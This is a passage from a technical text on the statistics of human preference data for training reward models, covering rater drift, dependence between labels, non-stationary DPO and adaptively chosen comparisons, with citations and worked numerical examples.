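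Sequence effects can also build up over a batch. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied 908 people who each labeled a batch of 50 tweets. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive language", possibly because people grew tired. But up to 15 people saw each batch in the same order, and the published standard errors match those calculated by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. If labels of the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the correct standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large, and the trend for hate speech would no longer be significant.

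None of these people chose between two AI responses. Contrast with the previous item may matter less when comparing responses, since it affects both of them, and a random display order cancels most of the effect of a rater's alternating between left and right. Fatigue could be more harmful. A rater who starts skimming after an hour might pick the longer response, so length would influence the choices more toward the end of every session.

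### Mixing and independent blocks

Theorists describe dependence that fades as mixing. They usually also assume that the sequence is stationary, meaning that a stretch of labels has the same joint distribution wherever in the sequence it starts. The coefficient $\beta(a)$ measures the dependence between the labels up to some point and those at least $a$ steps later, as the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if the two groups were independent. The sequence is mixing if $\beta(a)$ goes to zero as $a$ grows.

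Repeated tosses of one coin drawn from a bag of differently weighted coins are stationary but not mixing, because the first toss gives information about the coin's weighting, and so about even the millionth toss. For the same reason, mixing assumptions don't cover a rater's permanent taste for long answers, which calls for grouping comparisons by rater. They suit influences that wear off, such as a contrast with the last few responses. Comparisons affected by fatigue that returns in every session aren't strictly stationary, but a developer can treat whole sessions as the units.

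The statistician Bin Yu introduced the standard way to use mixing in 1994, and *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (2024) lists several generalization bounds that rely on it. Suppose dependence has practically vanished after 20 labels. The proof divides 10,000 labels into 500 blocks of 20 and takes every other block, which leaves 250 blocks with 20 labels between neighbors. It then replaces them with 250 independent blocks that have the same internal distribution. This changes the probability of any event by at most about $250\,\beta(20)$, so $\beta(20)$ must be below 0.00004 to keep the change under 1 percentage point. The ghost-sample argument then works again, with whole blocks swapped instead of single comparisons. The same steps apply to the other 250 blocks.

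The guarantee still holds, but it is weaker, because the square-root term in the ordinary generalization bound grows from 0.058 to 0.37 when 250 blocks replace 10,000 comparisons. If the dependence fades exponentially, the blocks need to grow only like $\log n$, and the bound shrinks almost as fast as for i.i.d. data. If $\beta(a)$ falls like $1/a$, the blocks must be somewhat longer than $\sqrt n$, and the bound shrinks slightly more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) uses the same technique for learning algorithms whose output changes little when one training example changes. Its results cover support vector machines and similar methods, but a large neural network may not be stable in this sense.

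The analysis with blocks of 20 is pessimistic because it counts each block as a single draw, however weak the correlations inside it. If successive contributions to the slope of the likelihood had a correlation of 0.03 that faded geometrically, 10,000 comparisons would carry as much information as about 9,400 independent ones. If answers tend to alternate, their average can even be more precise than an average of independent answers.

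The estimation bound also keeps its $1/\sqrt n$ rate. If dependence ends within 20 labels, fewer than 400,000 of the 100 million terms in the proof of Lemma 3.1 can have a nonzero mean. However, the lemma requires each deviation $V_i$ to have mean zero given the queries, and a contrast effect violates this if raters always see the same two queries in succession. Giving each rater a separate random order makes such biases average out.

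### How much old data to use

When the reward drifts, a developer has to decide how far back to go. Suppose the error from random choices is $w^{-1/2}$ when the developer uses the $w$ most recent labels, and the reward changes by at most $\delta$ from one label to the next. Labels at the far end of the window can then be off by $\delta w$, and the total error is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt w}+\delta w .$$

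The error is smallest with a window of $w=(2\delta)^{-2/3}$ labels. For $\delta=0.0001$, the best window has 292 labels and an error of 0.088, about a third of which comes from drift. With 1,000 labels the error is 0.13, and with all 10,000 it is 1.01, almost entirely from drift. Waiting for 100,000 labels would not help, because the best window would still contain 292. Collecting ten times as many labels per day would help, because it lowers $\delta$ to 0.00001, which increases the best window to 1,357 labels and reduces the error to 0.041.

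*Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) describes the same limit in general terms. If a learner knows only that the drift per example stays below some constant, its average excess error cannot be guaranteed to go to zero. The paper therefore assumes that cumulative drift grows slowly enough as data accumulate.

A system that stops collecting feedback does even worse when preferences change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for a user who switches once between two preferred actions at a random time. An agent that never uses feedback on its actions can't detect when the switch happened, so its expected errors grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the proof's construction, it is wrong in at least about a quarter of rounds on average. If feedback reveals the right action, an agent that updates after its first error following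 each switch makes errors in proportion to the number of switches.

### Generalization bounds with a discrepancy term

A generalization bound for independent comparisons from different dates limits the loss averaged over those dates. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2017), in *Generalization Bounds for Non-Stationary Mixing Processes*, extend such bounds to future data by adding a discrepancy between the training distributions and the target distribution. In its simplest form, with $\mathcal L_i$ for the expected loss under the distribution of comparison $i$, the discrepancy is

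$$\sup_\theta\Big|\mathcal L_{\text{next}}(\theta)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathcal L_i(\theta)\Big| .$$

If the training loss is 0.60, the sampling term 0.03 and the discrepancy 0.05, the developer can expect a loss of at most 0.68 on next month's comparisons. Unlimited past data would remove the sampling term but not the discrepancy. The i.i.d. bound is the special case in which the discrepancy is zero. The theorem also allows comparisons to be dependent, provided the dependence fades over time.

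The discrepancy reflects only changes that affect the loss, but it is the worst case over all parameters, including ones that training would never select. It can also be large when raters' preferences have not changed. If users start asking medical questions instead of coding questions, some reward models will do much worse on the new questions, although Lemma 3.1 would still apply to the old and new comparisons together.

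A developer can't calculate the discrepancy directly, since next month's comparisons don't exist yet. In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018), Kuznetsov and Mohri give bounds that require neither stationarity nor mixing, with a discrepancy that they can estimate from data under "mild assumptions". The basic idea is to use recent data as a stand-in for future data. But *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* describes the conditions for estimating an earlier version of the discrepancy as significant restrictions. For reward models, estimation is also difficult in practice, because a single difference between two waves of comparisons is little evidence about a third.

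### Bradley-Terry models with changing scores

If preferences change smoothly, a developer can estimate the reward as a function of time. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020) do this for sports teams, each with its own score, in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*. To estimate the scores at time $t$, they use a smooth curve called a kernel to give more weight to games played closer to $t$, then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted results. A team that didn't play in some week still gets a score for that week, because games from nearby weeks contribute.

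Their theorem assumes that every pair of teams plays at least $T$ games, spread fairly evenly over the period, and that the probability of winning changes at a limited speed. It does not assume that a Bradley-Terry model is correct at each date, since the estimates approach the best-fitting scores. With $N$ teams and a balanced schedule, the error in the scores shrinks like

$$\Big(\frac{\log N}{NT}\Big)^{1/3},$$

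whereas for constant scores the exponent is $1/2$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes eight times as many games instead of four.

The window calculation gives the same exponent. If $n$ labels fall within a fixed period, the drift per label is proportional to $1/n$, so the best window grows like $n^{2/3}$ and the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. The error goes to zero here because the developer collects more labels per day rather than collecting for longer.

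Later papers use other estimators for the same problem, including nearest neighbors in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (2021) and a spectral method in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023). A developer can't apply a schedule of repeated games to responses that each appear in a single comparison, but weighting comparisons by date works equally well with a reward model that shares features across responses.

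### Discounting old comparisons in DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply date weights to DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. Their version, non-stationary DPO, minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the time step of comparison $i$, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In DPO, the reward $r_\theta$ is proportional to the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become under the trained model than under the original one. With $\gamma=0.95$, a comparison counts about half as much as one that is 14 steps newer.

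The analysis assumes rewards that are linear in fixed features, queries that cover all directions of the feature space, and a similar number of comparisons in each time step. The true weights may change from step to step, but the total size of these changes must stay below a known budget $B_T$. The proof splits the estimation error into a learning error, which comes from random choices, and a tracking error, which comes from the difference between old and current weights. It bounds the learning error much as in Lemma 3.1, with independent deviations. The theory relaxes the assumption of identical distribution but keeps independence, so repeated raters would still invalidate it.

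With $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, the theorem bounds the trained policy's shortfall in current reward by order $d\,B_T^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. This can't be true in general as stated, because the assumptions allow all the drift to occur between the last training step and the present. Every comparison would then reflect the old preferences, and no method could learn the new ones, however large $n$ is. The same calculation gives the claimed rate if the drift is spread about evenly over the time steps, so the theorem seems to need this extra condition. Even then, the chosen $\gamma$ discounts old comparisons faster than necessary. Its memory grows like $\sqrt n$, and increasing that to $n^{2/3}$ would improve the rate to $n^{-1/3}$.

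Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. In a test with eight parameters, the true weights rotated during the middle third of 100 time steps. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 80 percent of current preferences for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97. The theorem's formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94 here, which is within that range.

They also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on three kinds of dataset with artificial dates. In the first, survey opinions shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and non-stationary DPO predicted over 60 percent of the final preferences, against about 55 percent for ordinary DPO. In the second, the labels switched from one reward model to another at a certain date. When the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, non-stationary DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage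 points. In the third, the criterion changed from helpfulness to safety, and the advantage was over 10 points when the change was gradual. Adding the date to the prompt did not help ordinary DPO much.

Without drift, both methods did equally well on the UltraFeedback data. This may not hold for smaller datasets, because with $\gamma=0.95$ the weighted data from 100 steps are only about as precise as equally weighted data from 39 steps. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know.

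### Measurements of drift in real preferences

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) contains the most extensive measurement. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The study selected 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period.

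Changes in prompts, in the website's interface or in how companies ran the models do not seem to explain the trend. It was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. It also appeared when comparing votes by the same voter over time (1.90 points a month), and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. Voters are identifiable only by network address, so some votes attributed to the same voter may come from different people.

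Choices between the two answers were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend in 2024. The 95 percent interval for the change over more than seven months was plus or minus 1.9 points, which corresponds to a change of less than 0.1 in the average reward gap. In 2023 the share fell by up to 9.4 points, but this estimate comes from few votes on a small set of early models.

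This is reassuring for developers who train Bradley-Terry reward models, which use only the choices. A developer who trains on absolute ratings of acceptability would have a larger problem, since the same rating meant different things in 2023 and 2024. But the stronger model's share is a coarse measure, because voters could come to value brevity more and formatting less without changing how often the stronger model wins. Discarding "both are bad" votes also changes the mix of queries over time, which can change which reward fits best when raters disagree.

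The same data show dependence between votes cast in the same week. When Chen and colleagues allowed for correlation only within model pairs, the standard error of the monthly trend was 0.07. When they also allowed for shocks that affect all votes in a week, it rose to 0.18, so the variance was more than six times as large.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people as they chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were the same every time and appeared twice per session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to these 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often for harder comparisons. For the 153 least consistent participants, models trained on one session made more errors the further ahead they predicted, and the increase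 was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

These results are consistent with drift, but participants would also have become harder to predict if they had grown more careless over time. The 6 to 20 percent figure combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so it doesn't separate random choices from changed preferences.

Retests of choices between AI responses are rarer and smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68 percent of cases, or 59 percent where their original preference was slight. The 68 percent figure could arise without any change in preferences, because a rater whose reward is constant and who picks the better response 80 percent of the time would agree with an earlier choice that often ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people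 rated a learning agent's behavior as they watched, and similar behavior received different ratings at different times. People may have come to expect more, but random ratings would produce the same pattern.

### What repeated queries can separate

Between two waves of collection, a vendor may revise the instructions and replace some raters, users may ask new questions, and new models may write the responses. Any of these changes, among others, could make the waves differ, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If only the prompts changed, the old comparisons are still valid evidence about the reward, and discounting them wastes data. If raters' considered preferences changed, discounting the old comparisons is appropriate. If raters misread the new instructions, the recent comparisons are suspect.

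A developer can tell these causes apart by including a fixed set of queries, with exactly the same responses, in every wave. The table shows which answers to compare.

| Answers to compare | What differs between them | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same raters, same stored queries, twice in one session | Position in the session | Random choice and sequence effects |
| Same raters, same stored queries and instructions, in both waves | Date | Change in individual preferences, after subtracting the disagreement found within sessions |
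| New and returning raters, same stored queries, second wave | Rater | Change in the pool of raters, mixed with the effect of experience |
| Raters assigned at random to old or new instructions, same stored queries, second wave | Instructions | Effect of the instructions |
| Same raters, stored prompts with old and with new models' responses, second wave | Responses | Whether one fitted reward describes choices between both kinds of response |

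Raters' experience can affect their answers, regardless of the date. In the Arena data, people who had voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. Raters may also remember their earlier answers, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are. Keswani and colleagues reduced this risk by changing the order of the patients and of their characteristics each time. Long texts are harder to disguise, so a developer might leave several weeks between repeats.

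To detect a shift from 50 to 55 percent in the share of raters who prefer the shorter response, a developer needs about 800 independent answers to stored queries in each wave, if the shift is to equal two standard errors. In the invented dataset, each of the 50 raters would have to use 16 of their 100 comparisons per wave on stored queries. Using the same raters in both waves cancels out their fixed preferences, but 50 raters may still be too few if their preferences change in different directions.

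Chen and colleagues show that fixed references can also correct for drift. For each model, they estimated monthly changes in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not involve that model, then subtracted those changes from the votes on pairs that did. This reduced the average trend across 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction worked because the drift was nearly the same for all models. If raters began to give length more or less weight, the shift would differ from query to query, and a developer could estimate it only if the stored pairs varied in length.

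## Comparisons chosen on the basis of earlier answers

Even if raters' preferences never change, their answers in one batch can influence the queries in the next. A developer might train a language model on January's comparisons and use it to write February's responses. The February raters then see text that depends on what the January raters preferred. Lemma 3.1 requires the developer to choose queries without looking at the answers, so it doesn't apply here. A different proof gives a somewhat weaker estimation bound, but it doesn't justify ordinary confidence intervals, and it fails if the reward model cannot represent the raters' preferences.

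### How answers influence later queries

Earlier answers often affect later comparisons through the responses, as in the weekly batches that Lambert describes, where the developer's current models write the text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a formal version of this loop in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. In each round, the developer draws a prompt from a fixed distribution, one response from the latest policy and another from the original policy. After the rater answers, the developer refits the reward by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far and derives the next policy from the refitted reward. The prompts are i.i.d., but the responses are not, because the latest policy depends on every earlier answer.

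Developers can also choose queries deliberately, which machine-learning researchers call active learning. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, observe that most RLHF projects pick prompts at random, and propose asking about the reward gap that is currently most uncertain. For linear rewards, their method selects the query with the largest value of

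$$\|z\|_{H_t^{-1}},\qquad H_t=\sum_{s<t}\sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta_t)\,z_sz_s^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $z$ is again the difference between the two responses' features and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. If only a few of the queries so far involve code, this quantity is large for pairs that differ in their code, and the method asks about those next. It therefore addresses a weakness of Lemma 3.1, which limits the error only on average over the queries in the dataset.

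Das and colleagues illustrate the danger of random selection with a set of prompts in which one prompt depends on a feature that the others lack. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random comparisons, the fitted reward has at least a 98 percent chance of ranking the two responses to the unusual prompt incorrectly, which loses 9.2 units of reward. This criterion measures the loss on the worst prompt, however, and the average loss over all the prompts is less than 0.001.

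### Where the fixed-query proof breaks

When comparisons are chosen on the basis of earlier answers, the choice of queries can reveal those answers. In the discussion of Lemma 3.1, the presence of the vendor's follow-up question reveals the first rater's answer, so the deviation $V_1$ no longer has mean zero given the queries.

The cross terms fail for a related reason. In the quadratic form $V^\top MV$, the weight on the product $V_iV_j$ is

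$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,z_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_j .$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ includes every query in the dataset, even those the developer chose after seeing answers $i$ and $j$. The weight and the product can therefore be correlated, in which case the weighted product need not average to zero.

Some active methods avoid this problem. In their experiments, Das and colleagues replace $H_t$ with a simpler matrix that omits the factor $\sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta_t)$. If the features come from a fixed network, as in their test with the language model GPT-2, that matrix depends only on the queries. The developer could then work out the whole sequence of queries before collecting any answers, so Lemma 3.1 applies unchanged. If the developer retrained the feature network after each batch, the queries would again depend on the answers.

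### The martingale repair

The fix is to condition each answer only on the past, not on later queries. Once the developer has chosen query $i$, the rater's answer is still a new random draw with probability $p_i$, so the deviation $V_i$ has mean zero given all earlier answers and the current query. Such a sequence of deviations is a martingale difference sequence, and its running total is a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the gambler may base each bet on past results but cannot make the next round favorable.

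Let $S_n=\sum_i V_iz_i$ be the running total that determines the slope of the likelihood. The remaining step is to bound its size relative to $\Sigma$, which is now random as well, using a self-normalized inequality. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proves one for least-squares estimation. The inequality concerns only $S_n$, so it also applies to the slope of the logistic likelihood.

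Their proof first considers a fixed direction $u$ in the feature space and the quantity

$$E_n(u)=\exp\Big(u^\top S_n-\frac18\sum_{i=1}^n(u^\top z_i)^2\Big).$$

Each answer multiplies $E_n(u)$ by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1, because $V_i$ has mean zero and its two possible values are 1 apart. The expected value of $E_n(u)$ therefore never exceeds 1, however the developer chooses the queries.

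The direction in which $S_n$ is largest depends on the data, so the proof cannot fix it in advance. It instead averages $E_n(u)$ over directions drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable spread, the average is

$$\det(A_n)^{-1/2}\exp\big(2\,\|S_n\|^2_{A_n^{-1}}\big),\qquad A_n=I+\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top ,$$

and its expected value is also at most 1. A nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

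$$\|S_n\|^2_{A_n^{-1}}\le\frac14\log\det A_n+\frac12\log\frac1\delta\le\frac d4\log\Big(1+\frac nd\Big)+\frac12\log\frac1\delta ,$$

if no feature difference is longer than 1. For fixed queries, the corresponding expected value is at most $d/4$, so the price of adaptivity is roughly a factor of $\log(1+n/d)$.

In the earlier example with 100 features, 10,000 comparisons and gaps of at most 1, the fixed-query calculation limited the root-mean-square error to about 0.25. The martingale bound gives 0.56 with 95 percent confidence. The two figures differ partly because the first uses an expected value. When both calculations use 95 percent confidence, the martingale bound is about 1.8 times as wide.

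Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also show that the inequality holds for all sample sizes at once, so a developer may stop collecting whenever the results look good. Ordinary error bars aren't valid under this kind of stopping. If raters are evenly split between long and short responses, a developer who keeps asking until long responses lead by two standard errors will eventually see that lead. The extra logarithm protects against such strategies, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that it can't be removed in general.

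Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, adapt the inequality to logistic models, where some answers are noisier than others. Their version weights each query by the variance of its answer:

$$H_n=\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

If the developer sets $\lambda$ to about $d\log n$, the length of $S_n$ relative to $H_n$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d\log n}$. The older inequality would give a limit larger by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest possible variance. With gaps of up to 5, $\kappa$ is 150 and the factor is about 12.

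Das and colleagues apply this line of work to preferences. Their Lemma 4.2 gives a region around the maximum-likelihood estimate that contains the true weights with high probability, even though the method chooses each query based on earlier answers. The region's radius grows like $\sqrt{d\log t}$ after $t$ comparisons. They also prove that the final policy's loss on the worst prompt shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors, because the method always queries the most uncertain reward gap. This bound still contains a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, which they believe is unavoidable when estimating rewards rather than only choice probabilities.

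The dependence on $d$ is a problem for language models, whose last layer can have thousands of features. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) replaces $d$ in the leading term with an effective dimension, which depends on how the data are spread across the features. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) derives inequalities that don't involve the number of features and uses them to build confidence sets for a regularized logistic estimate.

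None of these results allows for raters who make several comparisons and have lasting tastes. If the person who makes comparison 17 picked the longer response in ten earlier comparisons, those choices help predict $V_{17}$, and the mean of $V_{17}$ given the past is no longer zero.

### Biased averages

A martingale has the right mean at every step, but an estimate calculated from it may not. Suppose two responses are equally good and a developer asks two raters to compare them. If both reject the first response, the developer stops. Otherwise, two more raters answer. With probability 1/4, the first response ends with no wins in two comparisons. With probability 1/2, it has one early win and can expect one more, for a win rate of 2/4. With probability 1/4, it has two early wins and can expect a rate of 3/4. Its expected win rate is

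$$\frac14\cdot0+\frac12\cdot\frac24+\frac14\cdot\frac34=0.4375,$$

although every rater chose it with probability 0.5.

The expected number of wins is 1.75 and the expected number of answers is 3.5, so the ratio of the two is one half, as it should be. The bias comes from dividing each pair's wins by a number of answers that depends on what the answers were. If the developer does this for 1,000 pairs of equally good responses, the 1,000 win rates will average about 44 percent, whereas pooling all the answers will give about 50 percent. A reward model with shared features also pools answers from many queries, so its bias will usually be much smaller than that of a separate score for each response.

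Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the effect is general. They consider a procedure that repeatedly samples from several options and is more likely to return to an option the higher its average so far. When the procedure passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the expected average of every option is at or below its true mean. An option with early good luck gets more samples, which pull its average back down, while one with early bad luck may not be sampled enough for its average to recover. For example, if the procedure samples two fair options once each and then samples the leader again, both have an expected win rate of 0.4375, the same as in the stopping example.

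A developer who keeps comparing the most successful responses would meet these conditions, but one who chooses comparisons by uncertainty would not, so the bias could then go in either direction. Nie and colleagues suggest a modified likelihood that accounts for the selection and compare it with the simpler option of estimating from separate data not used in the selection.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

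An estimate can converge to the true value without being normally distributed around it. *Near-Optimal Inference in Adaptive Linear Regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this by simulating a common algorithm that chooses between two options with the same true mean. The algorithm picks the option with the higher observed average 90 percent of the time and picks at random otherwise. Over 5,000 repetitions of 1,000 samples each, the error in an option's estimated mean, divided by its usual standard error, is far from normally distributed. Intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors therefore don't have their nominal 95 percent coverage.

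Early luck determines how the samples are divided between the options. Which option gets most of them varies from run to run, so the share never settles near a predictable value. The usual theory of normality requires the matrix $\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ to approach a nonrandom limit after rescaling, which it does not do here. Much weaker conditions are enough for convergence to the truth. In linear regression, information must accumulate in every direction, but not too much faster in the best-covered direction than in the worst.

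Khamaru and colleagues restore normality by adding a correction to the least-squares estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{corrected}}=\hat\theta+\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top\Big)^{-1/2}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(y_i-z_i^\top\hat\theta\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the observed outcome. The algorithm sets each weight $w_i$ before it sees outcome $i$, so the weighted sum of the random errors is again a martingale, and the weights keep its total variance predictable. The resulting intervals are wider than ordinary ones. The theory assumes a linear model in which every outcome has the same variance, so it would need extending before a developer could use it with Bradley-Terry choices.

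Weekly batches offer a simpler solution. If a developer fixes all of a week's queries before collecting any of that week's answers, Lemma 3.1 applies to each batch on its own, given the earlier ones. Suppose six batches each give a separate estimate of the weight on length, with standard errors $e_1,\dots,e_6$. The error of each estimate divided by its standard error is approximately standard normal whatever happened before, so the sum of the six ratios is approximately normal with variance 6. This justifies the combined estimate

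$$\frac{\sum_b\hat\theta_b/e_b}{\sum_b 1/e_b}\qquad\text{with standard error}\qquad\frac{\sqrt6}{\sum_b1/e_b}.$$

If each of the six batches has a standard error of 0.10, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.041, the same as for six independent samples. Each batch must be large enough to estimate the weight by itself, and some may not be if the selection rule neglects length in some weeks. Khamaru and colleagues mention an existing least-squares estimator that also relies on batches, and note that such methods fail when the algorithm adapts after every answer.

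Misleading precision is a recognized concern in education research, where teachers compare pairs of essays and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. Researchers summarize the quality of the scores with a reliability coefficient,

$$\frac{\text{variance of the estimated scores}-\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the estimated scores}} .$$

Some systems pair essays whose current scores are similar, because those comparisons are the most informative. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning from the assessment researcher Tom Bramley that this pairing biases the statistics and inflates the reliability coefficient. This may happen because an essay with a lucky early win is then compared with other highly rated essays, some of which were also lucky. Winning half of those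 comparisons seems to confirm its high score. If the estimated mean squared error is 0.2 and such luck raises the variance of the scores from 1.0 to 1.5, the coefficient rises from 0.80 to 0.87, although the ranking is no better.

Jayasinghe and colleagues present a convergence guarantee for a Bayesian version of the model that holds if the system picks some pairs at random. But random choices alone do not make ordinary intervals valid. In Khamaru and colleagues' simulation, the intervals were invalid even though the algorithm made a tenth of its choices at random.

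### The error in a single weight

The martingale bound limits the error in all the weights together, but a developer may care about only one, such as the weight on length. If the comparisons are fixed in advance, a 95 percent interval for that weight extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, however many other features the model has. The martingale bound on a single weight still depends on the number of features. In a linear model with 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, it allows an error of about 22 standard errors.

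A better proof could not fully remove this problem, because Khamaru and colleagues show that, for some selection rules, every estimator of a particular weight has a mean squared error of at least order $d\log n$, in units of the squared standard error. With fixed queries, least squares has a mean squared error of 1 in the same units. Ignoring the logarithm, choosing queries adaptively can therefore multiply the typical error by $\sqrt d$, or about 10 for 100 features.

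Even with fixed queries, some combination of 100 estimated weights will typically be off by ten standard errors, but nobody can predict which one. An adaptive rule can use early answers to choose later queries so that a weight named in advance has an error that large. This is a worst case, and a rule that a developer would actually use may do much less harm.

Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models*, find that the penalty depends on how many features the selection rule controls. If a rule sets $k$ features on the basis of earlier answers and the other features are i.i.d., the error in any one of those $k$ weights grows by a factor of about $\sqrt k$ instead of $\sqrt d$, again ignoring logarithms. Controlling 4 of 100 features would double the error instead of multiplying it by ten. But the other features must be independent of the controlled ones,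 and a rule that sets response length probably also affects detail and formatting. A rule that picks whole responses by their uncertainty controls every feature, so $k$ equals $d$. Both papers study linear regression, and the exact factors for Bradley-Terry choices could differ.

### When no reward fits the answers

The martingale repair assumes that one set of weights gives every $V_i$ a mean of zero given the past. If raters disagree in ways that no single reward can represent, this is false, and the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs they see. Active selection changes those pairs. In the example with the responses A, B and C, the fitted gap between A and C is twice as large as each of the other two. A rule that favors close calls will select that pair less often. The other fitted gaps will then move from 1.32 toward 1.05, although nobody's preferences have changed.

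Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, analyze a similar problem that arises when a language model answers in place of human raters. Write $\delta(z)$ for the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus the human probability. Under the original distribution of queries $\nu$, the judge's errors shift the slope of the likelihood by $b_\nu=\mathbb E_\nu[\delta(z)z]$. If active selection makes query $z$ more common by a factor $\omega(z)$, the shift becomes

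$$b_\xi=b_\nu+\mathbb E_\nu\big[(\omega(z)-1)\,\delta(z)\,z\big].$$

The second term can be large even if $b_\nu$ is zero. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short responses, but the judge picks the long one 60 percent of the time for coding questions and 40 percent of the time for medical questions. If the two topics are equally common, the errors cancel and the weight on length is correctly zero. If the selection rule makes 80 percent of the queries coding questions, the judge picks the long response 56 percent of the time. The fitted gap then converges to 0.24 instead of zero, and more labels reduce its variance but not this error.

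The same formula applies to human raters if $\delta(z)$ is the difference between their choice probabilities and the best-fitting reward's predictions. These differences cancel under the original mix of queries, so $b_\nu$ is zero, but a selection rule that changes the mix can turn them into a bias.

Du and colleagues respond by estimating the human reward and the judge's bias together. They assume that the judge's log-odds equal the human reward gap plus a weighted sum of known features that describe the bias, and they include some trusted human labels. Some queries say little about human preferences because a change in the reward and a change in the bias would affect the judge's answers almost identically. The information that remains about the reward is

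$$A-CD^{-1}C^\top,$$

where $A$ is the apparent information about the reward, $D$ is the information about the bias and $C$ measures the overlap between them. With one feature of each kind and values $A=1$, $C=0.8$ and $D=1$, only 0.36 remains. The method selects queries for which this remaining information is high in directions that affect the final policy. It makes the selection from historical data, before it sees any of the new labels, so given those data the new queries count as fixed.

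In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, the method reduced an approximate measure of the policy's loss by 29.1 percent compared with a version that ignored the overlap. It also predicted held-out human preferences better. The method depends on features that describe the judge's bias accurately, and Du and colleagues show that errors in learning these features can reverse its advantage.

### Weighting by the probability of selection

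Importance weighting avoids the need for a correct model. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, consider a stream of i.i.d. examples. For each example, the developer calculates a probability $p_t$, which may depend on everything seen so far, and requests the label with that probability. A labeled example gets the weight $1/p_t$ in the training loss. Examples with $p_t = 0.1$ are labeled a tenth of the time but count ten times as much, so the weighted loss has the same expected value as if the developer had labeled everything.

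Suppose the developer in the biased-judge example requests labels for 80 percent of coding questions and 20 percent of medical ones. The weights are 1.25 and 5, respectively, the two errors cancel again, and the fitted gap returns to zero. Because the weights are unequal, the effective sample size is 64 percent of the number of labels.

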